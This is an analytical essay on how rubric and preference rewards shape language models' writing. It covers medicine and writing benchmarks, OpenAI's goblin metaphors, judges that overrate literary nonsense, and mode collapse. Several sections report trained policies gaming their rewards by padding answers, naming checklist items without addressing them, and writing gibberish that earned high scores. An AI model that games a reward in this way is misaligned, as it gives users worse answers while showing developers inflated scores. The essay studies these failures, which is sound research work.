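The imitation column shows the results of plain fine-tuning on about 26,000 ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning on the summed rubric in three of the four rows. On creative writing with the larger model, it gained 7.8 points, compared with about 3 for the summed rubric. ProRubric scored highest in three rows and slightly below imitation in the other. But the imitation answers were 19% to 55% longer than ProRubric's, which may have helped them.

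No human readers compared any of this writing. The researchers name human studies as a next step, and their science results show why. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained policy and GPT-5.6-luna almost always preferred the untrained one, so at least one of them must poorly predict what people want from a science answer. The two judges agree about writing, but both could prefer writing that readers don't, as GPT-4o and other models did in the tests with professional writers.

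### Why only some domains got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests a partial explanation for why quality fell most in medicine. A policy can raise a summed reward by naming checklist items without saying anything about them, or by adding real content that nobody asked for. Both work in medicine, but only the second works in science, where naming something like a derivation doesn't satisfy a criterion that requires one. Under four general criteria applied to every domain, such as putting the main request first and avoiding repetition, the 4B model's score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue.

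In writing it rose by 16.0, although by this explanation writing should have got worse too. Naming an item earned almost no reward, as in science, but adding unrequested content earned 18.9 points, compared with 10.8 in science. The added content also made answers fail the redundancy test more often than in any other domain.

The researchers say the reason "remains open" and suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text, while other policies add it at the end. Their follow-up experiment gives this little support, because with lengths matched, inserting material in the middle of an answer changed the reward about as much as appending it. The experiment used only 50 writing prompts, and it measured the reward for edited answers, not the quality of what a trained policy writes.

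A simpler possibility is that the untrained model's texts were thin. They had the lowest starting score of the four domains on the general criteria (38.9, compared with 45.6 to 52.2), leaving the most room to improve. More text can hide the one clear instruction a worried parent wants, but a reader who asks for a story may be glad of another scene. If so, the improvement should stop once the texts are full enough, and further training would start to pad them. The researchers tracked the decline over 300 steps only in medicine, so they can't rule this out.

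Another difference is that fiction has no equivalent of the physicians' criteria. The fall in medicine became visible because doctors had written down what matters in each case. The four general criteria for writing came from the researchers, and one of them, separating supported claims from uncertain ones, makes little sense for a short story. A policy could meet all four with a story that is well organised and relevant but lifeless.

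### Remedies

The evidence that grouping criteria helps with writing is mixed, despite the reversal in the example of the ten criteria. On the general criteria, one writing run with the original criteria grouped word for word scored 1.5 points above the plain sum, within the margin of error. ProRubric's rewritten groups scored 5.8 points higher in the corresponding run, and 8.3 higher on average over three runs. One overall mark for the whole checklist scored 7.6 points higher, also in a single run. So the all-or-nothing rule probably isn't what helps. ProRubric's paragraphs and the overall mark both make the judge consider several qualities together, which may matter more in a story, where the dialogue, pace and ending depend on one another.

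An overall mark removes much of the reason to use a rubric, though. A developer can no longer see which criterion earned the reward, and the judge can set its own weights for the criteria. It then works much like any other judge that scores a text, except that it has a checklist to refer to.

As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes it, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training. This makes reward from any one criterion less reliable, but it doesn't by itself fix the problem with adding up scores. If a program picks five of the van story's ten criteria at random each time, the draft with the broken ending still averages 0.9 and the better story still averages 0.7. Random omission might stop a policy from relying on a few phrases, but the easy criteria still add just as much to the average reward.

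A developer can also add a criterion against padding. In medicine, the researchers added the same item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2 with the summed reward, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. They don't count the item as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. When applying this item, the judge often marked answers down for detail that a second judge considered justified. A similar item could harm fiction, where detail is often the point.

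RLMR, a method designed for creative writing, uses a scalar reward model to score the quality of the prose. A separate judge passes a draft only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. For the van story, those constraints might include the length, the absent brother and the buyer's line of dialogue. Nobody has to turn "the ending feels earned" into a checklist item, and a draft can't make up for a missing requirement by meeting an easy one. But because the prose score comes from a scalar reward model, a policy that meets every constraint may still gain reward from padding or self-praise.

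The simplest remedy may be to use the rubric to choose training examples instead of using it as a reward. In medicine, the untrained model scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. Imitating highly scored answers raised the score to 66.3, while reinforcement learning on summed rubrics lowered it to 26.0. In writing, imitation produced most of Writer-R1's improvement and matched or beat the summed reward on Creative-v3. Choosing the best of six answers leaves the model little room to exploit the judge's mistakes, but it also limits how far the model can improve, because it can only imitate answers that have already been written. Reinforcement learning produced the last 0.047 of Writer-R1's improvement and ProRubric's lead over imitation on WritingBench.

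## Goblin metaphors and literary nonsense in GPT-5 models

Researchers can catch a policy exploiting its rubric by scoring the same answers against a second standard, but with a released chatbot, the first sign may be a user complaining about a strange word. OpenAI's GPT-5 models began comparing things to goblins in ChatGPT, and the company traced the habit to a reward for playful writing. The models also rate literary-sounding nonsense highly, according to Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He suspects that GPT-5 learned to write such prose from judges that rewarded it, but he has no access to OpenAI's training records to confirm this.

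### A reward that favoured goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company started checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include both words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company wasn't especially alarmed. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so "goblin" may still have been rare after the increase.

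The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and for one called "Nerdy", the model received a written description before each conversation. The description was of a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts don't mention goblins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

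OpenAI suspected the training because the word "goblin" had grown more common from one release to the next, although telling a model to be playful might be enough to make it mention goblins. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to go through texts that the policy had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, the team compared how the rewards scored texts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and texts with neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the texts with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

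The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, and OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the bonus was. There were at least 21, the smallest number that can give 76.2% (16 out of 21). If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, a bonus would appear in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so the tendency is probably real.

The reward may not have favoured the word itself. A text that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. The company could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the otherwise unchanged text, but it reports no such test. The effect on the policy is much the same either way, because if a goblin joke about memory leaks earns a high score, an algorithm such as GRPO makes the word "goblin" more likely along with the rest of the joke.

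OpenAI also doesn't say whether a judge applied the written description directly or a scalar reward model learned the style from comparisons. Either way, the target was OpenAI's own idea of a nerdy voice. Its account doesn't mention testing whether people who chose this personality enjoyed the creature metaphors.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy description was present, yet goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations. To find out why, the company tracked how often the policy mentioned goblins and gremlins during training. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the description.

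The same network writes responses with and without the Nerdy description, and nothing in reinforcement learning confines a habit to the prompts where it was rewarded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the frequency of goblins from one in 50 Nerdy responses to one in 10. Without the description, it might rise from one in 5,000 responses to one in 1,000. Goblins would still be rare there, but 39 out of every 40 ChatGPT responses are written without the description, so many people would eventually see one.

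OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring texts happen to contain "goblin".
3. The policy uses the word more often in later rollouts.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts.
5. The model trained on these examples uses the word even more.

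The fourth step allows the habit to continue after the reward is removed, because a model that imitates examples picks up the goblins in them. People checking the examples one at a time could easily miss the problem, since, as OpenAI points out, a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming. Imitating highly scored answers avoided much of the damage that rubric rewards did in medicine, but it also passes on any quirk that the scoring favoured.

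OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### What OpenAI removed

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less once the personality was gone, but this is little evidence about whether the reward had caused the mentions. The personality had produced two thirds of them, so retiring it would have reduced them whatever the cause.

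GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the idea that the habit no longer depended on the description. However, OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and it doesn't say whether that model had also trained on the Nerdy reward, so it's unclear how much the reused examples contributed.

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblin metaphors as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to prevent them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction works only where OpenAI inserts it, because it does not change the underlying model. OpenAI also published a command for Codex users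 who want the goblins back.

OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most convincing test of its explanation. The explanation is still much better supported than most accounts of a chatbot's style, because OpenAI could inspect the rewards, the rollouts and the fine-tuning data, while outsiders usually have only the finished model.

### Overused words and the people who label

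Chatbots were overusing "delve" and "intricate" long before the goblin metaphors appeared. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether training on human preferences was the cause. They compared two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The Base version had only learned to predict text, while the Instruct version had been trained further, including on preference pairs. The researchers split 9,853 abstracts from 2020, most of them medical, in half and had each version continue the first halves.

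The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base. This amounts to more than a hundred uses in the Instruct samples and about one in the Base samples. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 per million words in Base to 124.9 in Instruct. A few words are on the list by accident. "Radar", for example, is there because several abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct version stayed on topic.

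Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base, and 813 of them were also more common in Instruct's output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The later training therefore seems to have created the overuse, at least in this model. But that training also taught the model to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward argue that preference training is the most likely cause because nobody has shown that the other parts cause word overuse, but this is weaker support than evidence that the other parts don't cause it.

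To test the link more directly, the researchers checked whether people prefer text with these words. They had Llama Instruct write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords and threw out any with words, such as "realm", that readers might recognise as a chatbot's. They then chose 30 pairs of about equal length, in which one abstract had many of the words that Instruct favoured and the other had few. AI companies often hire labellers in Africa and Asia, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries there and elsewhere in the Global South where English is widely used. They excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices between abstracts.

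The participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their test treats every choice as independent, and the choices came from about 200 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis in the paper allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its z-score of 33.2 tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%, the relevant comparison. That z-score implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

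If the labellers' preference is real, though, even one this slight could lead a model to use a word very often. In the Bradley-Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a gap of 0.096 between the scores of the two abstracts. With a KL penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, that gap would raise the best policy's odds of writing the wordier abstract by a factor of 2.6, and with $\beta$ at 0.02, by a factor of about 120.

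The result for "nuanced" doesn't fit this account well. No word's use had grown more between the two versions of Llama, but when the wordier abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out and put people off. They hadn't planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

The experiment also doesn't show why labellers might like such words. Juzek and Ward consider where the labellers live and their age, since they tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Labellers might also skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality, in which case the labels would reflect their working conditions more than their taste. There is strong evidence that later training made Llama overuse these words, but little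 evidence that labellers' preferences were responsible, and none of the evidence comes from fiction.

### High marks for nonsense

Heilig published his first experiment in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. He argued that OpenAI had optimised the model to write prose that other language models rate highly, even if people find it incoherent. By March 2026 he had extended the tests to later models, up to GPT-5.4. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP news report in The Star, describes the work, which other researchers had not yet reviewed.

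Heilig began with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He asked the models to rate the text's literary quality out of ten, then repeated the test many times with versions that added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions made almost no sense. One that included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" still got a high rating. Heilig says that the models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with their reasoning features switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's rating of it.

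AFP prints none of the ratings, so we can't tell how large the effect was. Scores of 3 for the plain text and 8 for the nonsense would be far more worrying than scores of 5 and 6. The comparison is also a weak test, because the plain sentences are deliberately dull and many readers would rate them poorly too. A better test would be whether a judge prefers the nonsense to a good, coherent paragraph about the same man. AFP doesn't mention any human ratings of the sentences either. Most people would probably agree with Heilig that the extreme versions are nonsense, but some readers of experimental poetry might not, and the milder versions are harder to judge.

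It's also unclear whether the models were responding to the exotic words. *What is Good?* (2026) removed literary features from good passages and measured how far a model's ratings fell. Simplifying the sentence structure lowered the ratings most, in both models tested and in every repetition, while vocabulary mattered far less. Removing all the features at once lowered the ratings by 5.6 points. The model's explanations had cited intentional craft, layered depth and a distinctive voice as qualities it valued.

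These findings may be compatible with Heilig's. His extreme versions change the syntax along with the words, replacing short complete sentences with strings of fragments, and the judge may be favouring the fragments rather than the words. He could check this by putting the exotic words into the original plain sentences, or by breaking up the sentences without changing their words. Removing rare words from a good passage may also have a different effect from adding them to a bare one. Some passages in *What is Good?* came from published books that the models may have recognised, in which case the ratings partly reflect the books' reputations.

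Heilig's test has become harder to repeat. After he published the August experiment, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", which he took as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model could also have picked up the phrases from new training data or a web search. Once the model recognises a phrase, its judgement of that phrase no longer shows how it would judge unfamiliar text.

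### From judging nonsense to writing it

Heilig measured how GPT models judge prose, but his larger claim is about how models learn to write it. Companies increasingly use language models to judge the output of new ones. If a judge overrates pseudo-literary prose, a model trained on its scores will learn to write that prose. When that model later serves as a judge, it may overrate the same prose and pass the bias on to the next model. Heilig told AFP that he had seen such effects carry over from version to version.

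For this to explain GPT-5's prose, OpenAI must have trained the model's writing on the scores of a judge with this weakness. The policy must also have produced some pseudo-literary phrases early on, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already sometimes writes. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins by examining records of which rewards had scored which rollouts highly, but Heilig can't see those records.

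His mechanism is still plausible. The policy that Jia and colleagues trained with scalar rewards sometimes wrote gibberish that received top scores from a critic not used in its training.

A preference for nonsense could persist from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 even if no model judged another's writing. Successive versions probably share much of their training data and many of their methods. A model may also rate highly the kind of text it tends to write, as research on judges' preference for their own output suggests. In that case, GPT-5's preferences as a judge and its habits as a writer would have a common cause, and neither would have produced the other. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same judge, correcting the judge's preference for nonsense for only one copy, and have people read the resulting stories.

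Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the work, accepts that nonsense can bypass a model's judgment. But he told AFP it was "just not clear to me that it's so very different for human beings", and he expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. Ismayilzada and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. Non-experts gave higher creativity ratings to stories with more distinct words, though those stories weren't nonsense. Giving Heilig's sentences to human readers would be an easy way to test whether nonsense affects people similarly.

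Even if people turn out to be just as easily impressed, the weakness matters more in a judge used for training. A reader may tire of overblown sentences after the first few, but the judge scores every draft afresh and so keeps rewarding them. Shevlin similarly calls tasks with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", giving the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

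### Who the judge thinks wrote it

A judge's verdict can also change when the text stays the same. Haverals and Martin measured the effect of authorship labels with Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the story of a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, people and language models chose whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

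| Labels | People | 13 language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models were more biased than the average person. The true labels named Queneau, a celebrated author, so his prestige might have accounted for some of the effect. The researchers therefore repeated the models' test using the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again using "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The bias stayed about the same. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by the same 14 models, and the bias was 25.8 points.

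Ordinary readers can similarly like AI writing yet prefer to think a human wrote it. Politis' *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής*, a newspaper column from Cyprus, reports a study in which Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave 1,682 Americans one story each of about 1,000 words. Readers rated GPT-4's stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing. But they also gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human, and the labels were wrong half the time. The study used only three human stories and three by GPT-4, so its result for quality may depend on the particular stories. The effect of a label may also vary by genre. Appel, Malecki and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI label made stories set in the present day less absorbing but had a smaller effect on science fiction.

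These biases matter a great deal when people or models compare labelled human and machine writing, but less during training, where a penalty for machine writing would apply to every draft in a group and cancel out. The penalty could still have an effect if a draft's own text suggested who wrote it. For example, if one of the stories about the van began with a dedication to the author's late brother, a judge might think a human wrote it and prefer it. Training would then make invented dedications more common. Haverals and Martin didn't test this because they put their labels outside the text.

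## Why preference training narrows the range of writing

The goblin metaphors seem to have come from a reward that scored certain texts too highly. A policy can also become repetitive when the reward scores every text accurately. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a language model wrote from the same prompt, which asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left behind. Any of the three might win a comparison with another story, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to complain.

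When the range narrows, each text may be good and the fault is in the collection. In reward hacking, by contrast, a careful reader can find the fault in a single text, such as padding or self-praise. A reward model that scores one text at a time would score the tenth Elara story as highly as the first. A judge that compares two drafts has the same limitation, because it picks the better one even if both are about Elara. If all 16 rollouts in a GRPO group are the same good story, every advantage is zero, so the group does not move the policy towards a different story.

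Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse", where the mode is the most probable outcome. Pooling the preferences of readers with different tastes can cause it, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it would happen even if all readers had the same taste, because people prefer familiar text.

### Whether raters prefer familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and things that are easy to process. Zhang and colleagues expected the people who label preference data to show the same tendency, which they called typicality bias. They measured a text's typicality by the probability a base model assigns to it.

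Their main test used HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which answer was rated more helpful from the difference in typicality, measured as average log-probability per token. The weight on typicality was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. Being one standard deviation more typical than the other answer multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47, which gives a probability of about 59%.

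But one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised, and a base model may also assign a higher probability to clear, fluent text. The regression on the matched pairs had no other predictor, so some of the apparent bias could be a sensible preference for better-written answers.

The researchers also tested five base models on four other preference datasets, and found that the preferred text was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest results came from the Reddit summaries compared by Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, and the lowest of all was within the margin of error of an even split. This is weaker evidence about people, because the pairs weren't matched for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the four datasets.

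None of the five datasets consists of stories, and readers of fiction may behave differently. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' experiment, non-experts gave unusual stories lower ratings, which fits the claim, but experts didn't. The forum members whose votes were used in *LitBench* also often upvoted stories with a twist.

### How a small bias narrows the policy

Suppose the reward model has learned the labellers' bias along with their judgment of quality. Its score for a text $y$ is then

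$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log \rho(y)$$

where $q$ is the text's true quality, $\rho$ is the probability that the starting model assigns to it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting the biased score gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \rho(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log \rho(y)\right) = \rho(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

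Two equally good texts keep their original proportions when the exponent on $\rho$ is 1, but the bias raises the exponent above 1, so the more typical text becomes more likely relative to the other.

The starting model has two equally good openings for the van story. It begins with the buyer turning the key 60% of the time and with the woman cleaning out the glovebox 40% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the sixth power gives 0.0467 and 0.0041, which rescale to about 92% and 8%. The glovebox opening becomes rare, although no reader thought it was worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more preference pairs wouldn't help, because a reward model that learned the labellers' preferences perfectly would also learn this bias.

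The measured weights of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured them on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is the sum over its tokens. For a story of 300 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0019 on the sum. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.02 instead of 6.7, and a 60:40 split between two whole stories hardly changes. With the weaker penalty that DeepSeek used for R1 (0.001), the exponent is 2.9 and the split becomes 76:24.

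Small exponents can still matter over a long text. If one story's tokens are on average 10% more probable than another's, the first story gains on the second by a factor of 1.7 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Under this formula, a slight preference for familiar text could narrow a policy, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty and on how reward models treat typicality in practice.

### Imitation narrows the range too

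Training a model to imitate example answers also narrows the range of its writing. Zhang and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of its training. They asked each version to continue poems, then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, to measure how much the continuations differed in meaning. On a scale where 100% is the most varied, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after training on preference pairs.

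Each stage roughly halved the remaining variety, but the larger drop came before the model had trained on any preference pairs, so a bias in those pairs can explain only the second drop. Imitation does not always narrow the range. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that with some models and datasets, the fine-tuned model's output is more varied than the examples it learned from.

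Some of the base model's variety may also have been worthless, since off-topic text scores well on this measure. But *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier work in which base models did better than their aligned versions at tasks that need unpredictable output, including creative writing, so at least part of what training removes is useful.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five responses, each with its probability. They reason that the most probable reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most probable reply to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a varied list. For "Without a goodbye", this prompt produced an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

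The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with several commercial and open models. They compared it with asking for one text at a time and with asking for a plain list. In addition to using the automatic measure, they had people rate how different two texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure of variety | One text at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
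|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, people (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, automatic (%) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, people (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic (%) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, people (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list brought nearly all the improvement. For stories, people noticed almost no benefit from the list but a modest one from adding the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested verbalized sampling on questions with many short answers and found that it did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse.

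A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the quality of the poems and stories with the rubric from Creative Writing v3. The basic version of the method lowered the score by 4.3 points in smaller models and 2.7 in larger ones. Two other versions avoided most or all of this loss. In one the model reasons before it writes the list, and in the other it supplies more texts over several turns. With larger models, both raised the score. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method improves "human evaluation scores" by 25.7%, but people in that study rated how varied the poems were and weren't asked which were better.

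The theory behind the probabilities is also weak. Zhang and colleagues prove that a list with probabilities can reproduce the starting model's whole range of writing, but the list in their proof contains every possible text. A list of five stories can't reproduce that range. The stated probabilities can't be accurate either, because the chance of a model writing a particular 300-word story is far below 1%. Asking for probabilities may work mainly by telling the model to be less predictable. The researchers found that variety increased further when the prompt set a lower maximum probability for the texts.

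### Rewarding difference during training

A developer who wants varied stories without a special prompt has to bring the other drafts into the training signal. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do this by choosing preference pairs differently. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. A common recipe pairs the highest-scoring draft with the lowest-scoring one. Their version, DivPO, works as follows:

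1. The policy writes many drafts for a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The drafts near the top of the range of scores form one pool, and those near the bottom form another. A setting called $\rho$ (unrelated to the starting model above) fixes the size of the pools. At 30%, with scores running from 0 to 1, the pools are drafts above 0.7 and drafts below 0.3.
3. The most unusual draft in the top pool becomes the preferred text, and the most ordinary draft in the bottom pool becomes the rejected one.

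In the most successful version, "unusual" means improbable under the policy. If nine good stories about the van open with the key turning and one opens with the glovebox, the glovebox story will probably be chosen for training.

The team's headline result, a 74.6% gain in variety over DPO with a 6.4% drop in the quality score, comes from an experiment in which models listed only five keywords that could appear in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists contained 31 different words and repeated "witness" 11 times, while DivPO's contained 58 different words and received the same average score. The team then had the untrained Llama model write a one-paragraph story from each list. The table shows the number of different words across 16 stories with the same title.

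| Model that supplied the keywords | Different words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At the 30% setting, DivPO's stories used 15% more distinct words than DPO's and had a quality score 2.3% lower. At 50%, they used 30% more distinct words and scored 6.7% lower. Readers might not notice such differences in score, and no people judged the stories. The reward model that scored the stories had also chosen the training pairs, and DivPO picks the most unusual of the high-scoring responses, which a reward model scores least reliably.

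Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept all their preference pairs but weighted them differently. They used human stories from r/WritingPrompts and measured quality by upvotes. For each pair, they multiplied the training loss by the preferred story's deviation, which is its average distance in meaning and style from the other stories for the same prompt. They rescaled the deviations so that the most typical story has a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1. The model therefore learns most from stories that are both popular and unlike the rest.

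With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this brought variety in meaning close to that of the human stories. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the method increased variety by 23% and lowered the quality score, a prediction of Reddit upvotes, by 5%. Quality fell further when each prompt had only four stories, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat.

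Five of the researchers also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time. Against ordinary DPO, they judged the new model's set more varied in 62% of comparisons and DPO's in 26%. They also picked the new model's set as containing the best story more often than GPT-4o's (68% against 24%), but its lead over DPO (50% against 34%) could have been chance. Asking which set contains the best story favors varied sets, because the best of four very different stories can be excellent even if the average is no higher. The judges read summaries, so they were comparing plots rather than prose.

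One of the prompts was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote four stories about a nervous new leader, and in three of them a partner comforts the leader. Chung and colleagues' model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who discovers that the family hunts sea spirits. Judging from the summaries, the last two have no obvious connection with becoming king. A model can look more varied because it drifts away from the prompt, so developers need to check that its writing still follows the prompt.

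*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* adds variety to the reward by scoring a group of answers together. It uses the determinant of a matrix of the similarities between the answers, a number that approaches zero when any two answers are nearly identical. For two answers with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which is 0.96 when $s$ is 0.2 and 0.19 when $s$ is 0.9. A tenth story about Elara would therefore lower the whole group's reward, even if it were well written.

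*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) taught a model to switch into passages that resemble a base model's freer writing. Outside annotators rated this model's stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases.

A variety score is a proxy too, and a policy could raise it just by changing a character's name and city. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* went beyond vocabulary and general similarity to examine how stories open and how their emotions develop. Both still collapsed into a few patterns, even in models whose training was meant to preserve variety.

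### Similarity across developers' models

The same mechanism could make different companies' models resemble one another. Base models learn from much of the same text, so the same story is probably the most typical one for each of them. If each company's labellers prefer familiar writing, training would push all the models towards that story, even if the labellers' tastes differed in every other way.

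*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that a model's answers to a prompt resemble one another and also resemble other models' answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time. The responses reportedly formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label each comparison. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside pickpockets, glaciers and many rarer comparisons. In data that the original team shared with them, 90.2% of the answers used a river and 3.3% used weaving. So the picture of two clusters was wrong, but correcting it makes the river even more dominant. Time was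 also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues' stronger objection is to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*. The paper treated two answers as converging if their similarity exceeded 0.8, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11. But any two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format, even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might often choose a river too.

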